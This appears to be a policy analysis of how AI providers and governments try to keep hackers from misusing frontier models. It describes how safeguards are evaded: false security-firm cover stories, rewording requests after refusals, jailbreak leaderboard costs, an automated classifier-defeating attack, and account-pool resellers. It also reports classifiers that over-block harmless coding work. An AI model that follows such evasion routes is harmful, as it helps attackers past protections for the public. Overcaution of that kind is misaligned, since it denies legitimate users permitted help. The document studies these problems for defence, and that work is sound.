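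### Where providers draw the line

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *GPT-5.6* that a user who asks a model for defensive work gets much of what an attacker would need. He thinks a model either can write secure code or can't.

OpenAI decides which security work to allow partly by the scale of the work. The rules in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks, allow anyone to use the model to learn about security, fix code or look for flaws while directing the search themselves. They forbid long searches that the model runs largely by itself, and attacks that combine several flaws against other people's live systems. OpenAI reasons that its models are still better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended targets, so wide access does more good than harm.

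OpenAI also worries less about a jailbreak that works for only one request. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and finding a new trick for each would soon become slow and expensive. This argument is good when applied to narrow jailbreaks but weaker for cover stories. GTG-1002's operators told Claude they worked for security firms, and that one lie covered every small job they sent.

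Users can also reword a request until the model accepts it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to run a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. When Claude pointed out that the operator was scoring radio staff on their politics, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources.

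OpenAI adds a monitoring system that does not depend on the model's own refusals. One program picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a second model checks whether the answers are dangerous enough to block. On OpenAI's test set, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, so the system may miss a smaller share of dangerous requests in practice.

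The dangerous requests that a system misses are unlikely to be random, because a hacker who finds wording that works can use it again. If the misses were random, even a system that missed a fifth of dangerous requests would be useful, because fewer than one attacker in a hundred would get three past it in a row.

### Why Anthropic found hackers on Opus but not on Fable

In all the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and some kept going for weeks. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger models, Fable and Mythos. It says additional safeguards make these models much less useful for harmful hacking.

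Hackers also had less time to misuse Fable. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, but Fable was released on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June, after the US government restricted it, and brought it back on 1 July, so the public could use it for only about a quarter of those nine months.

Anthropic's records could also understate hackers' use of Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8. A hacker who tried Fable without success could therefore appear in the records as an Opus user, though it is unclear whether this happened in any of the published cases. Hackers skilled enough to get harmful help from Fable might also have been able to avoid notice.

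The best evidence that the safeguards made a difference comes from Zhipu, whose staff tried both kinds of model. According to Anthropic, after giving up on Fable they chose Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Only Anthropic saw this, but it had little reason to invent an account unfavorable to Opus. Zhipu still got its answers from the other American company's model.

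An independent test makes the comparison between Opus and Fable more puzzling. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested the same jailbreaks on several companies' models. The researchers used 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 more that experts had put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as hacking or biological weapons.

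| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for hacking requests to Grok at $24. A hacker whom one company turns away can therefore go to another at little expense.

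But Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8. Unless the hackers were all using older versions of Opus, resistance to universal jailbreaks can't explain why they turned up on Opus and not on Fable. They may not have needed one. Opus does a good deal of security work for anyone who gives a plausible reason, or no reason at all, and much of that work is useful in an attack.

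Fable 5 did much less of it. Anthropic knowingly set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger "safety margin" than on any earlier model. Broad restrictions may therefore explain Fable's clean record as much as good enforcement does.

Amazon researchers found a way around even these rules, getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report prompted the government's restrictions in June. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, so an attacker would have gained very little. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

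Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds to what other tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. UNC2814's cover story would score high on ease of use and ease of discovery, since anybody can claim to be a security expert, but its score for added ability would depend on the information the group got from Gemini.

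Google's models had a worse record than Fable. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* reports that one North Korean group consulted Gemini "multiple days a week" for technical support, and asked it for new malware code when they got stuck. Google published these findings in February 2026, before FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the test doesn't show how the hackers got their answers. Much of what state groups asked for was ordinary research and troubleshooting, which would not have needed a jailbreak.

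### What specialists can break

Britain's AI Security Institute has been trying to break the companies' safeguards since 2023. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours in a later generation of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The report also said that every system the institute had tested could still be broken in some way.

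In February 2026 the institute published a more serious result in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers and fully defeated them only once. The institute's new automated attack needed about $330 of model use to defeat them, and about $210 to defeat the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5. The test questions were about biological weapons rather than hacking. Claude's answers earned an average of 68% of the marks for technical detail with the attack and some basic prompting, and none when the classifiers worked.

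But few attackers could do this for a few hundred dollars. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack also needed 660,000 requests to Claude and 800,000 to GPT-5, from accounts the companies had agreed not to ban.

A large state-backed group could find enough accounts to send that many requests, since Alibaba sent more in a single day at its peak. But Alibaba mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, while an attacker using the institute's method would trigger the classifiers repeatedly. The institute therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one, though an account pool makes such patterns harder to see. Anthropic and OpenAI added defences against the attack before the institute made it public.

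The institute's test of GPT-5.5 a few months later is more relevant to hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

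Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in July. OpenAI's updates may have helped, but the two teams also tested different things. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and deliberately left out ones that adapt to the model's responses, though adaptive attacks are often more powerful. A determined specialist could therefore still jailbreak a model that passes FAR.AI's test.

The institute also got past the safeguards on GPT-5.6, another model that did well in FAR.AI's test. Penligent, a security company, cautions that the public evidence does not show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could repeat the institute's attacks. It also warns that a successful jailbreak may give an attacker nearly all of the model's normal capability.

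OpenAI says it has since made large improvements. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried different jailbreaks at random would still get past the model's refusals about once in twelve attempts, but OpenAI's classifiers might block the answer, and repeated refusals might draw attention to the account.

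An intelligence service can easily spare six hours of specialist work, even if it has to repeat the work whenever the provider finds and blocks its jailbreak. The best safeguards are probably more of an obstacle to criminals and amateurs who rely on techniques they find online. The institute also helps the companies catch up by reporting the problems its testers find, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

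### Access for vetted defenders

By restricting who can use a model, a provider can offer that model's strongest hacking abilities to defenders without relying on a classifier to recognise them. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but more safeguards. It gave Mythos only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

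The US government also has a say in who gets access. When Anthropic began restoring access in late June, the government had approved a first set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Other American partners and partners abroad had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials.

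OpenAI also admits individual professionals through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It is for qualified security researchers and defenders whose identity OpenAI has verified and whose work may need more than the standard model allows. They can get help with some work that OpenAI blocks for everyone else, such as exploits that combine several flaws and large automated searches for flaws. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI also set up Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted defenders different tiers of access to GPT-6 Astra.

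Anthropic says some criminal groups try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes or through AI companies' suppliers and outside evaluators. The company says that all of GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model failed, and that it found no use of Mythos for malicious hacking.

That record is encouraging, but a vetted organisation can still have an insecure computer or a dishonest employee. GTG-50020 got ordinary API keys out of an AI company's evaluation system. North Korean IT workers have found jobs at large American technology companies, and one who joined a company with access to Mythos might be able to use the model without dealing with Anthropic. Checking an organisation is much easier than checking everyone who works there, and the number of people with access grows as the programmes expand.

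### Identity checks in practice

Anthropic doesn't ask every customer for proof of identity. It can demand proof when it sees suspicious activity, such as reselling Claude or using it from China or Russia, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Most honest customers never have to show a document, but the checks also miss anyone who avoids suspicion, as Qian did in China by using a VPN. A reseller with thousands of accounts can abandon the one that Anthropic asks about.

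A determined fraudster can also pass the check. Besides attacking AI companies, GTG-50020 ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Its software opened accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, got through their identity checks automatically and saved the verified accounts for later use.

In another scheme, the group sent people to a fake verification page that passed everything on to the real service. Once a victim had completed the real identity check, the hackers took over the verified session. Better detection of forged documents would not have stopped this, because the victim's document and face were both real. Anthropic does not say that the group used either scheme against an AI provider, but a provider that relied on the same kind of check would have the same weakness.

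Even when a customer passes an identity check honestly, it only establishes who was there at the time. The customer may sell the account the next day, and a thief who steals a verified company's API key doesn't have to pass a check. Providers could repeat the check or look for sudden changes in how someone uses an account. Repeating the check would catch some people who bought their accounts, but it wouldn't help much against a reseller who pays the original owner to stay available for checks.

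Nationality is even harder to check. Location checks don't help, because a foreign student in Boston looks much like an American one. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* gives the same explanation.

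OpenAI says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets OpenAI limit the help a suspected hacker gets without having proof or closing the account. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer is treated less harshly than with a ban, but may have trouble finding out why the model refuses more requests.

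### What honest users lose

Anthropic admits that the classifier it trained after Amazon's report also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The developers of Ruby on Rails, a widely used toolkit for building websites, seem to have encountered refusals from Fable 5. When Ruby on Rails (2026) compared 17 models on 21 programming tasks in September, it praised the newer Fable 5.1 and said "it does security work now". Fable 5 still succeeded in 57 of 63 attempts, one fewer than Fable 5.1, so refusals can't have hurt its results much on those tasks. They would matter far more to someone whose job is finding security flaws.

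Defenders can apply for vetted access, but this is easier for a bank or a power company than for a volunteer who maintains free software in their spare time. Applicants have to prove their credentials and wait for an answer while attackers may already be looking at the same code. Foreign organisations wait longer if American ones go first, as they did with Mythos 5. Defenders in China and Russia, including those who deal with software flaws in hospitals, mostly can't apply at all.

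Identity checks and monitoring require all users to give up some privacy. An identity check gives another company the user's passport or driving licence, and perhaps a picture of their face, and hackers may break into that company. To find patterns across many conversations, the provider or its software has to compare what different customers write. Security researchers may be especially reluctant to accept this because their conversations can contain unfixed flaws. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant misuse, which may worry foreign customers even if they have done nothing wrong.

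Refusals often hinder defenders more than attackers. A company's security team can't reasonably lie about its identity or buy a stolen account to get around a refusal from Fable, but a hacker can do either, or download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

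## What governments have done about access

The providers' own rules do more than American law to keep foreign hackers away from frontier models. As of December 2026, no general US law stops OpenAI, Google or Anthropic from selling model access to customers in China. Each company sets its own policy, so Anthropic turns away Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad while OpenAI serves some of them.

Sanctions make the law stricter for North Korea and, to a lesser extent, Russia. Americans need a licence to supply almost any service to North Korea. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Russian sanctions extend to certain cloud-based services, but they are not a general ban. American companies also may not deal with anyone the Treasury has sanctioned by name, so OpenAI could not lawfully sell ChatGPT to Kimsuky, which used it anyway, presumably without disclosing its identity.

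If a hacker at a Chinese contractor buys access to Claude from a reseller in Malaysia, the purchase breaks Anthropic's terms but probably not American export law, unless the requests amount to something the law separately forbids, such as support for a foreign military intelligence service. If the reseller's phone numbers, bank cards and relay are all Malaysian, Anthropic has only the requests themselves as evidence of who is behind them.

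### Chips and rented computing

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has traditionally regulated things that Americans send abroad, such as chips, source code and technical plans. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

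The export controls on chips left a gap. A company needed a licence to ship Nvidia's best chips to Beijing, but a data centre in Malaysia could generally buy the same chips and rent them remotely to a customer in Beijing, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that such rentals could increase China's access to advanced computing by at least 60% in 2026.

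BIS narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

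The rule covers data centres in other countries but not those in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate that American data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that remote access was a feature of the earlier policy and not a loophole, and BIS's published opinions support that claim. But he also said there was "largely no difference" between using a chip remotely and having it, which is the main argument for closing the gap.

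None of this affects the hacker in the example, who isn't renting chips. If the hacker gave up Claude and rented chips to run Kimi K3, the minimum of 18 H100s would come to less than 3% of the threshold. The rule counts all of a data centre's customers from embargoed countries together, but a data centre with only a few of them could serve the hacker without a licence. The chip rules are more of an obstacle to Chinese AI companies, which need thousands of chips to train new models. The rules could slow the development of the open-weight models that hackers use, without doing much to stop hackers from running them.

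The November rule also removed AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from the list of controlled technologies. The Biden administration had added the weights of certain closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the control. The control would have applied to sending a model's files abroad, so it would not have affected the hacker using Claude through Malaysia, who never receives them.

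### The June order against Anthropic

For a few weeks in 2026, the Commerce Department acted as though it already had power over access to models. On 12 June it ordered that a licence be required before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. The order led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone.

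The department cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some reason to worry about those services, but says using this power against every foreigner was unprecedented.

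It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that someone who uses Fable sees its answers but not its weights or source code. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

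The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The essay compares this with compiled software. A skilled person can sometimes turn compiled software back into source code, but the rules still don't treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison works well for somebody who asks Claude a few questions, but it is less convincing for a company that collects answers in bulk to copy the model.

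An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lifting the restrictions did not settle whether the department had the power to impose them, so other providers could still get a similar letter.

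The order kept everyone away from Fable, including the hacker in the example. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus, which hackers were already using.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may give BIS the authority that the bureau seemed to assume in June. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. A Senate version was still awaiting a vote on 30 July, when Freshfields thought Congress might pass it as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate.

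The House and Senate versions would cover different hackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says the House text appears to cover software that people use over the internet, which could give BIS clear authority over access to American models. The Senate text covers only rented infrastructure, such as servers and chips. It could apply to a Chinese hacker who rents chips to run Kimi K3, but not to one who uses Claude. The institute wants the Senate to add managed platforms for training and running models, because customers could otherwise use them to get much the same computing power.

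Supporters of the bill mostly talk about chips. *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges senators to stop "foreign bad actors" from using advanced chips through the cloud. Few supporters seem to have had chatbot accounts in mind when the bill was drafted, so the House version might give BIS more power over models than they wanted.

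Neither version would restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules under it. Even if BIS required licences for Chinese users of Claude, the Malaysian reseller would still hide the hacker from Anthropic. The House bill might help indirectly. Freshfields says it applies where somebody knows about the remote access or is negligent about it. If BIS held providers to that standard, a provider that ignored obvious signs of reselling could face a penalty, so it would have more reason to investigate pools of accounts.

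### Identity checks for cloud customers

The proposal that comes closest to dealing with resellers dates from January 2024. The Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that the commerce secretary could restrict customers from particular countries. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document.

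Even if the department enacted the rule, it would probably not cover most sales of model access. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the definition of a covered service as one on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". Server rental fits this definition. Someone who uses Claude through an API sends requests to software that Anthropic has chosen, so the Malaysian business would not count as a reseller under the rule. The rule would be more useful against a hacker who rents servers to launch attacks or run an open-weight model.

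The Commerce Department could extend the rule to model access, so that the reseller would have to ask the hacker for a passport. A reputable reseller might do so, but one that already breaks Anthropic's terms probably wouldn't, and the department has little power over a small business in Malaysia. Anthropic could check the people who hold the reseller's accounts, but it might find that they were all real Malaysians. The check would still make a pool of accounts more expensive, especially if each person could verify only one, because the reseller would have to recruit somebody new for every account it lost.

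BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The Chinese buyer, for example, must run rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. No comparable American rule requires OpenAI or Anthropic to check their remote users.

### Action against copiers and contractors

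Congress is also considering action against organisations that misuse access. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess attempts to copy American models and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The bill would still need to pass both chambers.

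Sanctions could hurt a company such as Moonshot, which wants American customers and may need foreign suppliers. They would matter much less to the hacker in the example, who isn't copying Claude. They also couldn't take back a copied model that people had already downloaded. The list might be more useful if it included resellers that supplied the copying campaigns, because the same resellers may serve hackers.

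The White House memo on distillation that Michael Kratsios signed the next day created no new legal limits. In it, the administration promised to share intelligence about copying with American AI companies and to explore ways of holding the copiers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Sharing intelligence could help with the hacker in Malaysia if an agency knew which relay the contractor used and told Anthropic, which could then look for the relay's other accounts.

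The Indian news agency IANS reports in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, so it would depend on companies noticing the misuse and being willing to risk upsetting a customer. Several AI providers already share such findings with the authorities.

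Prosecutors can act against the people who run hacking infrastructure. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the web domains of a scanning platform and a proxy relay that belonged to a group of contractors the FBI calls QTFY. Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's military and Ministry of State Security. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate.

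A seizure like this could cut off the hacker in the example if it took down the Malaysian reseller's relay. But QTFY had been operating for about eight years, since May 2018, before the seizure, and a reseller can set up a new relay within hours. An arrest does more lasting damage, as it did to the 911 S5 proxy network, but the operator has to be in a country that will cooperate with American police. Lee does not say that QTFY used its relay to reach AI models.

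### The dispute over mandatory checks

The case for compulsory identity checks is that hackers can otherwise choose the provider with the weakest checks. A company that asks for a passport may also lose honest customers to a competitor that doesn't, which wouldn't happen among American providers if they all had to ask. A law could cover middlemen too. Without a law, a reseller that OpenAI rejects under its own rules can try another company.

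The companies that would have to carry out the checks have practical objections. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that the department's 2024 proposal lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and gave too little guidance on what an acceptable check would be. It also said the department had ignored the limits on what providers can find out about their customers. AI companies face such limits too, especially when they sell through cloud platforms.

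Checking nationality would be harder still. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers consider whether they needed to control access by nationality. With such controls, any employer with foreign staff would have to decide which of them could use the software. Nationality checks aimed at Chinese spies would mostly affect people like the Canadian employees of the company that sued.

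Other objections concern surveillance, because a provider that checks identities and keeps conversations has a record of what named people asked. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this hurt its standing with customers. Foreign companies may be particularly wary of letting American providers keep such records. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, which thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent chips in third countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. Honest foreign customers might avoid American models for the same reason.

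In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that the order didn't meet that standard and that other public models could already do what had worried the officials.

Those who think access rules are futile argue that hackers can use other models instead. Lee cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. He argues that the switch also makes hackers harder to detect, because Chinese AI companies don't report misuse of their products as Anthropic and OpenAI do. On this view, strict identity checks could make matters worse by driving hackers away from the services most likely to catch them.

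That is a serious drawback, but some access rules can still be useful because even a delay can help defenders. It weakens the case for checking everyone, because ordinary users would give up their privacy while the hackers with the most to hide could download a model. Checks on resellers and on customers who open accounts in bulk would affect far fewer people. These checks would still miss the hacker in the example if the Malaysian reseller lied, but the reseller would have to keep lying about thousands of accounts.

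## How much AI has added to state hacking

The importance of keeping state hackers away from frontier models depends on how much the models help them. Individual cases are a poor guide to this because companies tend to publish the striking ones. Totals would be a better guide, and companies and governments have published a few, but none measures exactly how much the models help.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

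In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to match with MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, so the 832 are only some of those Anthropic banned.

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Among the 832 users, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had probably already broken in, whereas some of the users who asked for malware may never have used it.

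Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. A user who builds dangerous malware therefore scores fairly high even if Anthropic knows of no victim. The score is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but Guru and colleagues stress that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

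The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of this. To explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement in one year, so at least part of the rise is probably real. Some of the rise may come from improvements in Claude, since a more capable model contributes more to the same request.

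The study doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to state hackers. It also counts each account as one attacker, so a group with a pool of accounts could be counted several times.

Banned accounts are not a fair sample of all attackers, because the study could include only hackers who used Claude and whom Anthropic caught. A careful hacker may use an open-weight model, or give Claude only the harmless-looking parts of the work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the data therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. The study probably also leaves out many beginners who made one or two clumsy requests, because they left too little to analyse. Among all hackers who use AI, the share who use it inside networks could be well above or below 6.5%.

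### Google's count of zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group also counts the zero-days that attackers exploit, which it can do without seeing what hackers ask a model. The table combines yearly totals from TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* with newer monthly figures from Otto, who rounds the 2025 average to eight a month.

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
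|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| Earlier in 2026 | not given | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

The total fell by about a fifth in 2024 and only partly recovered in 2025, even though AI models improved throughout both years. It evidently depends on a lot besides AI.

August 2026 is harder to explain by chance. If zero-days came to light independently at an average rate of 11 a month, fewer than one month in 400 would have 22 or more. Such months should be somewhat more common than that, because one group may use several zero-days at once, so they are not fully independent. The number would also have to stay high for longer to count as a trend.

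Even a lasting rise wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Attackers may have found the flaws without AI, and defenders may have gotten better at noticing attacks. Software makers were also examining their code unusually closely that summer and issuing security updates at record rates.

The monthly figures also don't separate zero-days used by spies from those used by criminals. In May 2026 Google linked one zero-day exploit to AI, but The Next Web reports that it came from a criminal group planning to attack many victims at once. Google didn't think the group had used Gemini.

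Counting flaws also doesn't show how many break-ins occurred, because a spy may use a zero-day against a single ministry while a criminal may use one against thousands of companies. Government agencies dealing with attacks that use AI say many of them don't need a zero-day.

### The official warnings

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC explained that attackers were using publicly available frameworks, originally made for testing defences, with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is useful evidence that hackers use resellers, because most of the other evidence comes from AI companies.

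The NCSC also stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they also generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect.

A week later the NCSC published a warning that sounds quite different, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) links the warning to two AI models' success on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. The two warnings are compatible, because in November the NCSC was describing real attacks, many of them with cheap models, and in December it was responding to what the best models could do in a simulation.

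The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes "largely automated" attacks since at least October on organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. A Trump administration executive order told agencies to use the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

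Neither warning appears to blame a state. The NCSC refers to "threat actors", a term that covers individuals as well as intelligence services, and Skinner notes that the FBI did not identify who was responsible. The FBI did publish server addresses linked to the attacks, which other investigators can compare with their own records.

An earlier FBI alert, from 13 November, came closer to blaming states. Martin reports that it warned of both criminals and state-sponsored groups using one of the free frameworks. But the alert's opening, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted, refers only to "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and highlights two campaigns. In one, which the FBI describes as financially motivated, thieves took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, which the passage does not attribute to a state, hackers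 compromised customers of a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 connected organisations.

CISA has dealt with "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. The warning therefore doesn't show whether AI accounts for a large or small share of attacks on the government.

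Some figures exist for state attacks, but they cover attacks both with and without AI. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports a count by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, for the first five months of 2026. He also attributed three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. Estimating how much AI added would require knowing how many of those attacks used it and whether the hackers could have managed them without it.

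### Faster versions of old attacks

The most cautious view is that AI mainly helps states do what they were already doing, but faster and more often. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

Much of what state hackers ask AI models to do fits this view. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a China-linked group that used language models to profile important targets, translate deceptive messages, write disguised malware and fix commands that failed after a break-in. Intelligence services did all of this before chatbots, though they needed translators and programmers.

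If this view is right, attacks should become faster and more frequent while their methods stay familiar. The prediction about methods has held up well. CISA, like the NCSC, says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the attackers' methods or the flaws they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German authorities have also described familiar attacks that now move faster.

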